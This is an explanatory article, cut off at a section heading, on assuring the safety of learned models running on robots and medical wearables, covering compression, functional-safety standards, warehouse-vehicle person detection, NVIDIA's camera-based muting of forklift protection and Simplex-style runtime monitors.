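# Safety and trust in robots and medical wearables that run learned models on the device

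## What on-device models are and why they are hard to assure

An on-device model is a model trained from data that runs on a chip inside a robot or wearable device instead of on a remote server. Engineers also call the field "edge AI", after the edge of a network, where the sensors and motors are. Warehouse vehicles, drones, surgical tools, insulin pumps, watches and humanoid robots increasingly act on the outputs of such models. A wrong output can injure someone, because it often moves a machine or prompts a medical decision. The established methods for showing that a machine is acceptably safe were developed for a different kind of software.

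In conventional software, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as "if the scanner reports an object closer than half a metre, cut power to the wheels." The developers of a learned model instead gather examples, such as thousands of images with the people in them marked, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the outputs match the markings well enough. The resulting rule exists only as the combined effect of those numbers, and a deep neural network, the most common kind of learned model in these devices, often has millions of them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that developers hope a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, but have no strong method to guarantee it.

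### From training to the chip

Training a model takes far more computing power than using it. Developers therefore usually train models centrally, in the cloud or on their own premises, and then send them to devices, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes in guidance of July 2026. The devices are far less powerful than the machines used for training. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) reports that edge devices often have less than 8 gigabytes of memory, a tight fit for a language model. A microcontroller, the cheap single-chip computer in a wristband or a motor drive, may have only a few tens or hundreds of kilobytes of working memory, according to Darvishi (2026), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*.

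So developers compress the model. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) sorts the methods into four families. Quantization stores and computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage to a quarter but introduces rounding error. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Tensor decomposition replaces a large table of weights with several smaller ones that approximate it. Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" model. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) reports that developers commonly settle for quantization on mid-range chips, since it is easy to apply. On microcontrollers, they may have to design the network itself to fit the available memory.

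Software tools then turn the model into code for one particular chip. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, a white paper from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, divide this path into four steps: importing the model from the training software, quantizing it, optimizing it (for instance by deleting layers that no longer have any effect) and generating the code. Each step can shift the outputs a little, so they set a budget for the sum:

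E(import) + E(quantization) + E(optimization) + E(code) ≤ E(required)

Each term on the left is the error that one step adds, and the right-hand side is the largest total error that the safety requirements allow. For a network that estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor, the limit is one degree. Good test results for the model on a developer's workstation therefore do not establish how the program on the chip will behave.

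Once installed, the model performs inference, computing outputs from new sensor data. In Darvishi's example, a motion sensor that recognises gestures measures acceleration along three axes 62.5 times a second. Each two-second sample contains 62.5 × 2 × 3 = 375 numbers, or 750 bytes. Ordinary code reduces these to 33 features, such as the strength of the motion and its dominant frequencies. A small network then converts the features into four scores that add up to one, perhaps 0.91 for a left-right wave, 0.06 for a circle and 0.03 shared between the other two classes.

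A score of 0.91 does not mean the model is right 91 percent of the time. Darvishi warns against treating these scores as calibrated, and recommends adding fixed rules around the model, such as a minimum score or a requirement that several successive windows agree. Changing one of these rules changes what the device does even if the model stays the same, so makers need to test and version the whole processing chain together. The chain must also keep up with this sensor, which delivers a new reading every 16 milliseconds. If the model runs too slowly, the device loses data or reacts late.

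### Why makers run models locally, and what it costs

The most obvious reason to run a model on the device is to avoid delay. A vehicle moving at two metres per second travels 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and an exchange with a distant server can take that long. The exchange can also fail if the connection drops. Local processing also lets audio and health data stay on the device, although the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security cautions that this does not guarantee privacy. Radio transmission also uses energy, which matters for devices with small batteries. Many products make decisions locally but rely on the cloud for updates, record-keeping or backup.

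Running a model on the device limits its size to what the chip's memory and power supply permit. Usually no larger system checks its decisions as they are made, so mistakes that such a system might have caught can go through. Long periods offline delay security patches and outside supervision, and anyone who gets hold of the device can try to copy or tamper with the model. Records also tend to be sparse. Darvishi recommends logging aggregates such as average confidence, rejection rates and event counts, partly to protect the user's privacy. Such a log can reveal a slow decline in performance, but it will probably not let an investigator reconstruct a single accident.

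A model's performance can decline slowly as its surroundings change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Even small changes, such as a different microphone gain, a sensor mounted at another angle or a new enclosure, can be enough to make a model trained on laboratory recordings fail. Makers try to contain the problem with an operational design domain, the written list of conditions under which a system should work. Scholz and colleagues begin with limits on torque and speed for their motor controller, then refine these into limits on the electrical noise in the network's sensor signals.

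One response to changing surroundings is to use an adaptive model, which adjusts its parameters during use. A locked model's parameters change after release only if the maker issues an update. Adaptation is appealing for a watch or an insulin pump because bodies differ, but it undermines testing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, warns that continuous improvement gradually moves a function away from the behaviour its developers rigorously tested. Locking preserves that behaviour, including its errors, while the surroundings continue to change. When the maker does update a locked model, it sends the same file to every unit, so one bad update can put the same new fault into thousands of machines at once.

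### What functional safety assumes

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps the risk from malfunctioning control systems below a stated level. It uses safety functions, each meant to protect against a particular hazard by bringing a machine to a safe state or keeping it there. The IEC (2022), the standards body for electrical technology, describes a safety function by what it must do and how reliably it must do it.

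When someone presses the red emergency-stop button on a production line, every drive that could hurt a person must lose power. Before designing anything, the engineer writes down what that involves. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers to the main standard for machine controls, lists the details that the standard requires, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function must be active, the machine's behaviour on loss of energy, and the conditions for a restart. This detail matters, since a study of 34 control-system incidents cited by IEC traced 44 percent of them primarily to the specification.

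The engineer then has to connect the program to those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks: that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the program satisfies the specification, and that anything in the program that doesn't come from a requirement is harmless. This is manageable for an emergency stop, because a reviewer can find the instruction that opens the relay and trace it back to the requirement it implements.

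Hardware, unlike code, wears out, so safety engineers estimate how often it will fail. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) treats the emergency stop as a chain of button, logic and drives, and adds up the dangerous failure rates of all the links. The total helps determine the performance level (PL), a grade from a to e for a machine's safety function, tied to its allowed rate of dangerous failures per hour. Level a allows just under one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, and level e just under one per 10 million. A low enough failure rate is not sufficient, because the designer must also guard against mistakes in design and software.

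The level a safety function needs depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. A paper-cutting guillotine needs level e because its operator reaches under a fast blade all day. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that the relevant standard treats the emergency stop as complementary to the primary means of reducing risk. It is there in case a guard or light curtain fails or someone bypasses it.

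### What a learned model lacks

A learned model usually has no complete written specification. A developer can write "detect every person in the vehicle's path" but cannot list every way a person might look when crouching, carrying a box or standing half behind a pallet. This difficulty is a large part of why developers use learned models. The training data then serve as the specification, and ISO/IEC warns that a model will be incorrect where the data leave out important cases. The missing cases are often the dangerous ones. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) points out that rare failures and unsafe situations are scarce in the datasets.

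Neural networks also lack traceability, because their behaviour comes from all the weights together. A reviewer can print every weight and still not find the one that implements a given requirement. The check for unrequested content cannot be applied either, since no part of the network derives from a requirement in the sense the check assumes.

Whether failure rates apply to learned models is more contested. Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, which come from how a system was built. A locked model does not wear out, and if it misreads a certain image, it will misread that image every time and in every unit. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that hardware failure-rate methods do not apply to learned models, citing their scale, their non-deterministic behaviour and the failures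 that emerge only at the level of the whole system. Non-determinism is a weak reason for a locked network that maps an input to an output, but the other two are stronger. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) offers a partial solution. For a detector in an emergency braking system, it treats each missed image as a random event with a constant probability, assuming that images arrive at random from a defined range. The randomness comes from the images, so the method can give a failure rate even for a fixed network. That rate is usable only while the images in use resemble those behind the estimate, and distribution shift breaks that condition.

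More testing does not make up for these difficulties. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for some number of hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run for as long again are about even. Demonstrating a very low failure rate this way would take impossibly long trials. In conventional engineering, reviewers have also examined the design and have reasons to think it contains few faults or none, so a feasible amount of testing can justify much more confidence. They have far less of this prior knowledge about a learned model.

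ISO/IEC acknowledges that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. According to DGUV, the software section of the 2023 machine-control standard has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. ISO/IEC is still working on a fuller technical specification, and the comment period on the draft of one part, which gives examples of application, closed in April 2026.

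### Reliability, explainability and human oversight

People often use the word "trust" for three different questions. Reliability concerns how often a device is wrong under stated conditions. Explainability concerns whether anyone can find out why it produced a particular output. Human oversight concerns whether a person can, in practice, notice a wrong output and correct or stop the system in time.

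A hypothetical wristband calls an ambulance when its model detects a fall, unless the wearer cancels within 30 seconds. It catches nearly every serious fall, so it is reliable in that respect, but it is not explainable because it produces only a score and no reasons. Human oversight works better for false alarms than for missed falls. The wearer can cancel a call triggered by dropping onto a sofa, but when the model misses a real fall, no countdown starts, and an unconscious wearer cannot call for help.

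The band's maker might add an explanation method, which reports the inputs or features that drove a model's output. After an alarm, the wearer's phone might then show a sharp jolt followed by stillness. That explanation may be accurate even when the alarm is false, because throwing the band onto a bed produces the same pattern. A high detection rate is also little guide to whether an alarm is correct. The relevant measure is the positive predictive value, the share of a device's alerts that are correct. If two alarms in ten follow real falls, it is 20 percent.

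Oversight depends on how people use a machine as well as on its controls. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. For example, a carer may see that a patient is bruised and unsteady but not investigate because the patient's wearable band gave no alert. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also warns that autonomous systems may act faster than people can intervene. A robot arm may strike before anyone can reach its stop button, however well the button works. The Centre advises that shutdown controls should not depend on the AI to work.

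### Guarding a model and assuring it

When engineers cannot fully specify or inspect a component, they can either distrust it and build a guard around it, or collect evidence that the component itself is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives. They favour the guard, but see the two as ends of a spectrum and expect most systems to need some of each.

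A guarded design adds a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system in operation and can override the learned part. The monitor may hand control to a fallback controller, which is simple and well understood. For example, a drone may be safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Neither system uses learning, so engineers can assure both by the older methods, and the quality of the model that flies the drone the rest of the time hardly affects the risk that the drone leaves the airspace.

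A safety monitor is harder to assure when it has to recognise things. To check that a self-driving car's next move is safe, a monitor must know where the pedestrians are, and finding them normally takes another learned model. A simpler monitor, such as automatic emergency braking, avoids some of that dependence, but it intervenes abruptly and addresses only forward collisions. If it is too sensitive, it brakes unnecessarily, or the main system has to choose worse manoeuvres to avoid triggering it. Using two different learned detectors to back each other up generally helps, but how much is hard to establish, since a scene that is difficult for one may well be difficult for the other.

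The alternative is to argue for the model directly through an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby also use assurance cases for guarded systems, where less of the argument depends on the model. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) builds on AMLAS, a framework that guides developers in building such a case for the learned component throughout the machine-learning lifecycle. According to AMLAS, the argument means little apart from the wider system and the setting in which it operates.

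The evidence has to support claims precise enough for a test to disprove. Scholz and colleagues require their motor network's estimated angle to stay within 3 degrees of its undisturbed value, with a probability of at least 95 percent, for every disturbance of the sensor signals within a listed range. An engineer can test this requirement, but it allows up to one estimate in twenty to fall outside the tolerance and does not cover unlisted disturbances, so the researchers combine it with monitoring during operation.

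In practice, the two approaches are layered. Bloomfield and Rushby envisage a first guard that uses some learned perception and has some evidence of its own, a simpler or differently built guard that monitors the first, and so on down to a component that engineers can specify, inspect and assure by conventional methods.

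## A warehouse vehicle that must not hit people

An automated guided vehicle carries goods through a warehouse or factory without a driver, often along the same aisles that people use. ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers these vehicles and autonomous mobile robots, which plan their own routes. Some of them use learned models to navigate or to recognise loads, but the part that keeps them from hitting people usually contains no learned model.

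### The scanner and the stop

Most vehicles rely on a safety laser scanner mounted low on the body. A rotating mirror sweeps pulses of infrared light across a flat plane a little above the floor, and the scanner times the reflections. Light that returns after 20 nanoseconds has bounced off something three metres away. The scanner compares each distance with a programmed outline called the protective field. If anything lies inside it, the scanner switches off its output signal, and the vehicle's safety controls cut drive power and apply the brakes. This is called a protective stop. ISO (2023) calls this kind of device a "virtual bumper" because it does the job of a pressure-sensitive bumper without contact.

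The field has to be at least as long as the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time that the scanner, controls and brakes take to respond, and a is the deceleration. If t is half a second and a is one metre per second squared, a vehicle moving at one metre per second needs one metre to stop, and a vehicle moving at two metres per second needs three. The installer therefore programs several protective fields, with a margin for measurement error and worn brakes, and the vehicle switches between them as its speed and steering angle change. Many vehicles also have a longer warning field that slows them down before anything reaches the protective field.

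Engineers can assure this arrangement by conventional methods, because the requirement is to stop if any measured distance falls inside the field. They rate the whole chain from scanner to brakes under ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels. Safety scanners for these vehicles are typically rated at level d. Their makers calculate the failure rate from component data, the structure of the circuit and the share of faults that the self-tests catch, so they don't have to run a scanner until it fails.

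The ISO standard also sets conditions for the operating zone, the defined area in which a truck runs, and has an annex on preparing it. The standard excludes areas open to the public and requires tests of person detection. ISO has already marked the 2023 edition for revision.

### What the stop costs

At two metres per second, the vehicle in the example needs three metres of clear floor ahead. In a narrow aisle or a tight turn, the scanner's field would touch the racking, so the vehicle has to slow down until a shorter field fits. The scanner measures only distance, so it reacts the same way to the corner of a pallet, a loose strip of plastic wrap and a person's shin. In each case, the vehicle waits until the way is clear.

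Loading a trailer is particularly difficult for autonomous forklifts. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, explains that their onboard sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which slows them to a crawl or stops them. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* adds that walls, loads and other vehicles block the sensors' view, for instance around a blind corner. A camera with a neural network could in principle fix much of this. If it can tell a person from a pallet, the vehicle can pass close to the pallet at speed and drive cautiously near people. NVIDIA sells the hardware for such systems and promises fewer false stops and higher throughput, but gives no measurements of either.

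Better person detection would not prevent every accident. In 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. The robot worked as designed, but nobody had considered what it was carrying. The account gives no sign that a learned model made an error.

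A second accident is closer to the hazard that scanners guard against. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, draws on a US workplace-safety record from June 2021. An employee was working on one automated guided vehicle when another approached and broke his leg with its forks. The entry gives no cause and mentions neither sensors nor a learned model, so it is not evidence for or against learned detection. It does show that people can get hurt during maintenance, when they may be bent over or half hidden by a machine, positions that camera-based detectors have trouble with.

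### Three million hours

Suppose a maker wants to replace the scanner with a camera and a neural network at the same performance level, d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. There is no table of component failure rates for a neural network, so the maker might try to show that the system meets this limit by running it and counting failures.

If dangerous failures occur at random with a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

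P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The maker wants a test run long enough that a system failing at the maximum allowed rate, λ, would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a failure. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives T = ln(20) / λ, or about 3 / λ. With λ at one in a million per hour, T is about three million hours. One vehicle running day and night would need some 340 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about four months. That sounds feasible, but a single dangerous failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts at zero with each new version of the model. Distribution shift is another problem, since three million hours in tidy warehouses with trained staff may be a poor guide to how the vehicle will perform in a messy warehouse in December.

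Developers usually report the share of people that the model finds in a set of test images, which is not simple to convert into an hourly rate. If a camera delivers ten frames a second and a detector misses a person in one frame out of 100, the detector makes 360 misses an hour when somebody is always in view. Nearly all of them are harmless, because the detector checks another frame a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of nine in a row would be one in a billion billion.

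The tries are not independent. A detector that fails to recognise a man crouching behind a box will probably fail again a tenth of a second later, because he is still crouching and the box is still there. Ten seconds of this produces 100 missed frames and one dangerous situation. Encounters between a person and the machine are a better unit:

dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of missing the person for too long in one encounter

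With 20 encounters an hour, level d requires that probability to stay below one in 20 million. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a pose or garment that the detector consistently fails to recognise, the failure rate is 0.02 per hour, which is 20,000 times the limit. The same detector could still score 99 percent on a test set of individual images. The maker therefore needs to know which people the model misses and for how long, which an average over frames does not show.

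### A person detector built step by step

Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that worked with Infineon on the motor controller, has published a study on building such a detector. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes an indoor production hall where a fixed robot arm works, trained staff walk around with tool boxes, and automated guided vehicles deliver goods. Cameras watch the area around the arm. The arm must stop if a person comes near, but it keeps working if a vehicle does, because a collision between the two machines does not count as a safety hazard.

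The learned model therefore protects people from the arm but not from the vehicles. The researchers assume that the vehicles have their own stopping mechanism that doesn't use AI, and leave them out of the study.

They turned to the car industry for a method. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, contains a safety lifecycle for machine learning. Developers define safety requirements, specify and collect data, choose a model, evaluate it and then deal with the weaknesses they find. They repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for an assurance case, and they keep monitoring the system after release. Developers can start with an unfinished specification because they use the failures from each round to improve their specification.

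The researchers began with a hazard analysis, following ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machines, and ISO 13849-1. Their top-level requirement was that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. They then divided this requirement among the parts of the system. Physical safeguards can meet some of it, and the model had to have a "sufficiently low" rate of false negatives, or cases where it misses a person who is present. Using ISO 13849-1 and IEC TS 62998, a specification for sensors that protect people, they set this at performance level b, or fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which is ten times more lenient than level d. Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge that deriving a requirement for a model from one for the whole machine is "non-trivial", and they consider a complete specification at the outset infeasible.

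The operational design domain came next. It has three parts: the environment (such as light, temperature and particles in the air), the things that move, and the scenery, including anything that might hide a person or cast a shadow. Each entry has limits and assumptions. For people, the limits are 1,600 millimetres per second for walking, 2,000 millimetres per second for arms and legs, and 2,000 millimetres per second squared for acceleration.

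The speed limit determines how far away the cameras must detect a person. If detecting a person and stopping the arm together take 1.5 seconds, someone walking at the limit covers 2.4 metres before the arm stops, so the cameras have to pick them up at least that far from the arm's reach. A worker who breaks into a run is outside the domain, and the safety argument no longer covers them. The site therefore has to use training and floor layout to make sure that people don't run. If the detector turns out during development to be sensitive to something nobody had listed, the developers add it to the domain.

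To collect data, the team hung three cameras from the ceiling of a laboratory hall. They recorded colour and depth from different angles, so that a person hidden from one camera might be visible to another. Staff drew boxes around the people and vehicles in the images. The team looked for scenes in which common detectors fail, and recorded more examples of any situation that was underrepresented. They also warn that a model may learn accidental patterns, such as responding to brightness when all the good examples come from bright days and all the bad ones from the night.

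The team could use publicly available object-detection models for the detector itself. They added a motion detector that uses conventional image processing, with no learning, in case a model fails to recognise someone in an odd position. This is a sensible backup, but it misses people who keep still and also responds to passing vehicles, so motion alone is not enough to determine whether the arm should stop.

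### What the Fraunhofer test found

The test set contained 2,520 frames with 7,532 marked people. The model missed 1,897 of them, about 25 percent. The set was deliberately hard, with hidden and fully covered people, so this rate does not estimate performance on an ordinary day, but it is still far from the requirement.

The researchers then considered combining successive frames, so that the system fails only if it misses the person in all of them. They looked for the number of frames n that satisfies:

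0.2518^n < 10⁻⁵

The answer is nine frames. The paper states that this holds only if the errors are statistically independent, with no systematic weaknesses. But its own test found such weaknesses, including with a person bending down to tie a shoe and another behind a carried box. Tying a shoe takes much longer than nine frames, so the same error could persist through all of them.

The formula has another problem, even if errors are independent. It compares the probability of missing a person in one group of nine frames with a number of failures per hour. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. With a person always in view, the system would miss the person throughout a group about 0.016 times an hour, some 1,600 times the limit. By the formula as published, just two more frames would be enough to reach level d, which alone is a reason to distrust it. The test was also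 small. Its 2,520 frames are about four minutes of video at ten frames a second, while by the arithmetic above, demonstrating level b would take 300,000 hours without a failure.

The researchers sorted the dangerous misses into three groups and chose a countermeasure for most of them, rather than presenting nine frames as the solution. They rely on the several camera angles for people who are partly hidden. They chose the motion detector for unusual poses, which are rare in common training sets because people there mostly stand or walk. For unexpected appearance, such as a fire-protection suit, they suggest more varied training images and techniques that adapt a model to new conditions. Each measure requires another pass through the loop, and the paper reports no second set of results. If no measure works, the developers must renegotiate the requirement under the lifecycle, perhaps by relying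 more on a fence.

The lesson about metrics is probably the most useful to other developers. Mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, can be high while a systematic error remains, so Kurzidem and colleagues recommend looking at absolute numbers of misses and false alarms. They also recommend testing general properties of the model, for example that adding a tiny amount of noise to a clear image causes no more than 0.01 percent new errors. Much of the work was manual, including looking through frames to find what the misses had in common. They conclude that there is no straightforward way to build a safe system that uses AI, and that it takes many small improvements.

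### A gate that recognises faces

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) followed much the same standards and reported far better figures in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology written with the Swedish research institute RISE. They designed a gate to an area with a rotating machine. A camera outside the gate identifies whoever approaches. If the person is on the approved list, the gate unlocks and the machine drops to a low-energy mode. The dangerous error is mistaking a stranger for an approved colleague, the opposite of the one at Fraunhofer, where the danger is overlooking someone.

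The students photographed three people and a set of "unknown" scenes, 1,800 images in all, and trained a small convolutional network, a common type of neural network for images. They tried four ways of preparing the images and averaged five training runs for each:

| Image preparation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greyscale | 97.6% |
| Colour, resized | 97.5% |
| Cropped to the face | 96.7% |
| Cropped and greyscale | 86.5% |

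In an earlier version with shorter training and a single run, the greyscale variant reached only 76 percent. The ranking of the variants could therefore easily change, and the students say that random splitting of the images caused part of the variation.

None of this shows that the gate's network is better than the Fraunhofer detector. The Fraunhofer team filled its test set with difficult cases, while the students took their test images from the same collection as the training images, with the same people in the same surroundings. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson acknowledge that this probably inflates the accuracy. They point out that their network has to choose among the classes it knows, so it may give a stranger a high score for one of them. The control logic keeps the gate locked unless the score is at least 0.95, which is a good default but doesn't help when the network gives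 a wrong answer a score that high.

The test was also too small for its purpose. The target was to admit at most 1 percent of unauthorised people, but only roughly 30 of the test images were "unknown". Even if the system had rejected all of them, its true error rate could still be almost 10 percent, by the same reasoning that leads to the three million hours. The target itself also looks too weak. The thesis expects about ten uses a year and accepts one wrong admission in ten years, or about 11 in a million hours. It assigns this function to level c, which allows fewer than three. These figures support the students' description of the system as an early-stage concept and not a certifiable product.

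### Cameras that switch a forklift's protection off

Learned detection is moving into commercial products. In *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*, Dotson (2026) reported the June 2026 launch of a package of safety hardware and software. Its main computer, IGX Thor, runs neural networks on one part of the chip and safety logic on another, the "safety island", which has its own power, clock and connections. NVIDIA rates the island as capable of SIL 3, a demanding grade in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. This grade concerns malfunctions of the electronics, not whether a neural network on the same chip recognises a person in a fire suit.

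One of the package's example applications addresses the forklift that can't work inside a trailer. Cameras in the building watch the loading area, and a neural network detects and tracks people and forklifts in their images. Other software turns the tracks into events, such as a person entering a restricted area or a forklift crossing a virtual tripwire at the trailer door. It combines events from several cameras and throws away any that arrive late. A decision component then tells the forklift whether to keep its onboard protection on. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* gives the rule. The forklift's safety function goes off if three things are true:

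- the forklift is in the trailer
- the count of people in the trailer is zero
- nobody is in the restricted area

In every other case it stays on or comes back on. Switching it off this way is called muting, which ISO defines as the temporary automatic suspension of a safety function. Muting is well established, but conventional designs base it on simple signals, such as light beams that a pallet interrupts in a fixed order. Here it depends on a network classifying a space as empty.

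If the cameras wrongly report an empty zone, the rule is satisfied and the forklift drives at full efficiency with its protection against hitting people suspended. It disregards its onboard sensors, even if they are working perfectly and the person is in range. The example software adds one to its count when someone crosses the tripwire into the trailer and subtracts one when someone leaves, so a single missed crossing can leave the count at zero for a person's entire visit. Any remaining protection depends on the installation, because NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the decision logic to the integrator, the firm that adapts the system to a site.

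The design deals much better with faults it can detect. A runtime monitor checks the images for blocked lenses, lost connections and unfamiliar conditions, such as steam or failing lights, and the forklift's own protection comes back on when the monitor finds any of these. If the decision component stops receiving messages, or all the sensors fail, it orders the protection back on and keeps it on until an outside controller asks for a release and every fault has cleared. But if the network overlooks a crouching worker in a sharp, well-lit image, the mistake may not trigger any of these checks.

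The separation between network and safety logic depends on the installation. IoT Tech News (2026) reported that the decision component runs only on the safety island, but NVIDIA also documents a version that runs on the main processor with everything else.

Safety and productivity still appear to conflict, although NVIDIA's announcement concludes that they are "no longer in tension". If one person an hour walks into the loading area while the forklift is in the trailer, and nothing else protects them, the cameras must miss fewer than one such entry in a million to meet level d. The announcement gives no miss rate. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept. This checks the design but does not certify an installed system. For certification, a customer can first go to NVIDIA's own accredited inspection lab, which checks how the customer has integrated NVIDIA's components,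 and then to an independent certifier for the final decision.

### Should learned detection carry safety at all?

In the EHS Today article on the bear-repellent accident, Michael Bearman argues that a learned model should not control the system that stops the vehicle. MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk* identifies him as chief administrative and safety officer of the robot maker Vecna Robotics. Bearman welcomes AI for navigation and routing, but he says the stopping system must follow defined, verifiable logic and work even when the navigation model misreads its surroundings. He argues that a learned safety system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. He compares its errors to a chatbot's invented citations, except that a 3,000-pound vehicle acts on them.

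The chatbot comparison is loose, since a person detector does not compose text. The demand for independence is well founded, but it doesn't justify "never". It means the navigation model can't double as the safety system, though a second learned detector could still meet the demand if it were separate from navigation and had its own evidence and hardware. The objection about verification remains, and the Fraunhofer and Chalmers results support it for now, since neither comes close to showing a failure rate acceptable under ISO 13849-1.

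The case for certified learned detection starts with the limits of scanners, which cannot detect people around corners or slow a vehicle for a person but not for a pallet. These limits make vehicles slower and less flexible. Still, many vehicles today share aisles with people under a scanner's protection, so NVIDIA exaggerates when it says that traditional safety methods no longer work once robots leave their cages.

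How much the maker must prove depends on whether the learned detector can cancel stops or only add them. With a detector that only adds stops, such as a camera at a blind corner that slows approaching vehicles, a missed person is no worse off than with the scanner alone, and the maker has to prove little more than the absence of side effects. If the detector can cancel stops, as in the trailer, every miss removes a protection that would otherwise have worked, so the network itself must meet level d. However, most of the gain in throughput comes from cancelling stops.

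Certifiers also lack a machinery standard written for learned models. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, sets no requirements that a product could be certified against. In June 2026 NVIDIA still described the fuller specification meant to follow it, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as upcoming. NVIDIA helps lead that work and Fraunhofer IKS contributes to it, so some of the people writing the rules also build the systems. In the meantime, developers borrow from the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800, as the teams at Fraunhofer and Chalmers did.

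## A rover whose neural network is guarded by a simpler controller

The safety scanner on a warehouse vehicle can stop the wheels no matter what the navigation software commands. The Simplex architecture extends this idea from stopping to control in general by pairing a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, such as a neural network, with a fallback controller. A runtime monitor selects which one drives the motors. Engineers proposed Simplex in 1994 for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks, including one for insulin control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds its runtime assurance on Simplex, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

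A guard of this kind has already saved an aircraft, though the untrusted controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes. The system used the aircraft's motion and needed no information about why the pilot was not pulling up. A neural network's guard can likewise work without information about why the network chose an action, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the guard's safety analysis.

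### When the monitor has to act

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still keep the machine safe. If it waits until something goes wrong, it will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. For a vehicle heading for a wall, the last safe moment to switch follows from the same stopping-distance formula as a scanner's protective field, and it comes sooner if the fallback has weaker brakes.

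Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two such systems, one for a pendulum and one for a small rover, and described them in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. Most of the group work at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa. They released a preprint of the study in September 2025.

### Two software worlds on one chip

The neural network in such a system usually runs under Linux with a machine-learning framework. Both are large codebases, and the frameworks' developers did not follow safety-related programming practices. If the monitor ran on the same operating system as the network, a crash or an intruder could disable both. Running them on separate computers would avoid this, but a small robot may not have the space or battery power for two.

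Nesti and colleagues instead use a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the chip and divides it into virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own processor cores and memory. For the pendulum, Linux and the neural network get three cores and 2 gigabytes of memory. The monitor and the fallback controller get one core and 256 megabytes, and run under a real-time operating system, which is designed to finish tasks by fixed deadlines.

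Only the real-time side can read the sensors and drive the motor. It sends the pendulum's state to Linux through one channel and reads the network's output from another, which holds only the newest message. The hypervisor, CLARE, also reserves cache space and memory bandwidth for each side. Otherwise a busy network could slow down the monitor, even without changing its code.

This arrangement separates only the software, so a fault in the chip's power supply could still stop both sides at once. The study also assumes that CLARE's security features work, without testing them against attacks. Three of the seven authors report equity in Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE, which is another reason for an independent test of the isolation.

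### Balancing a pole

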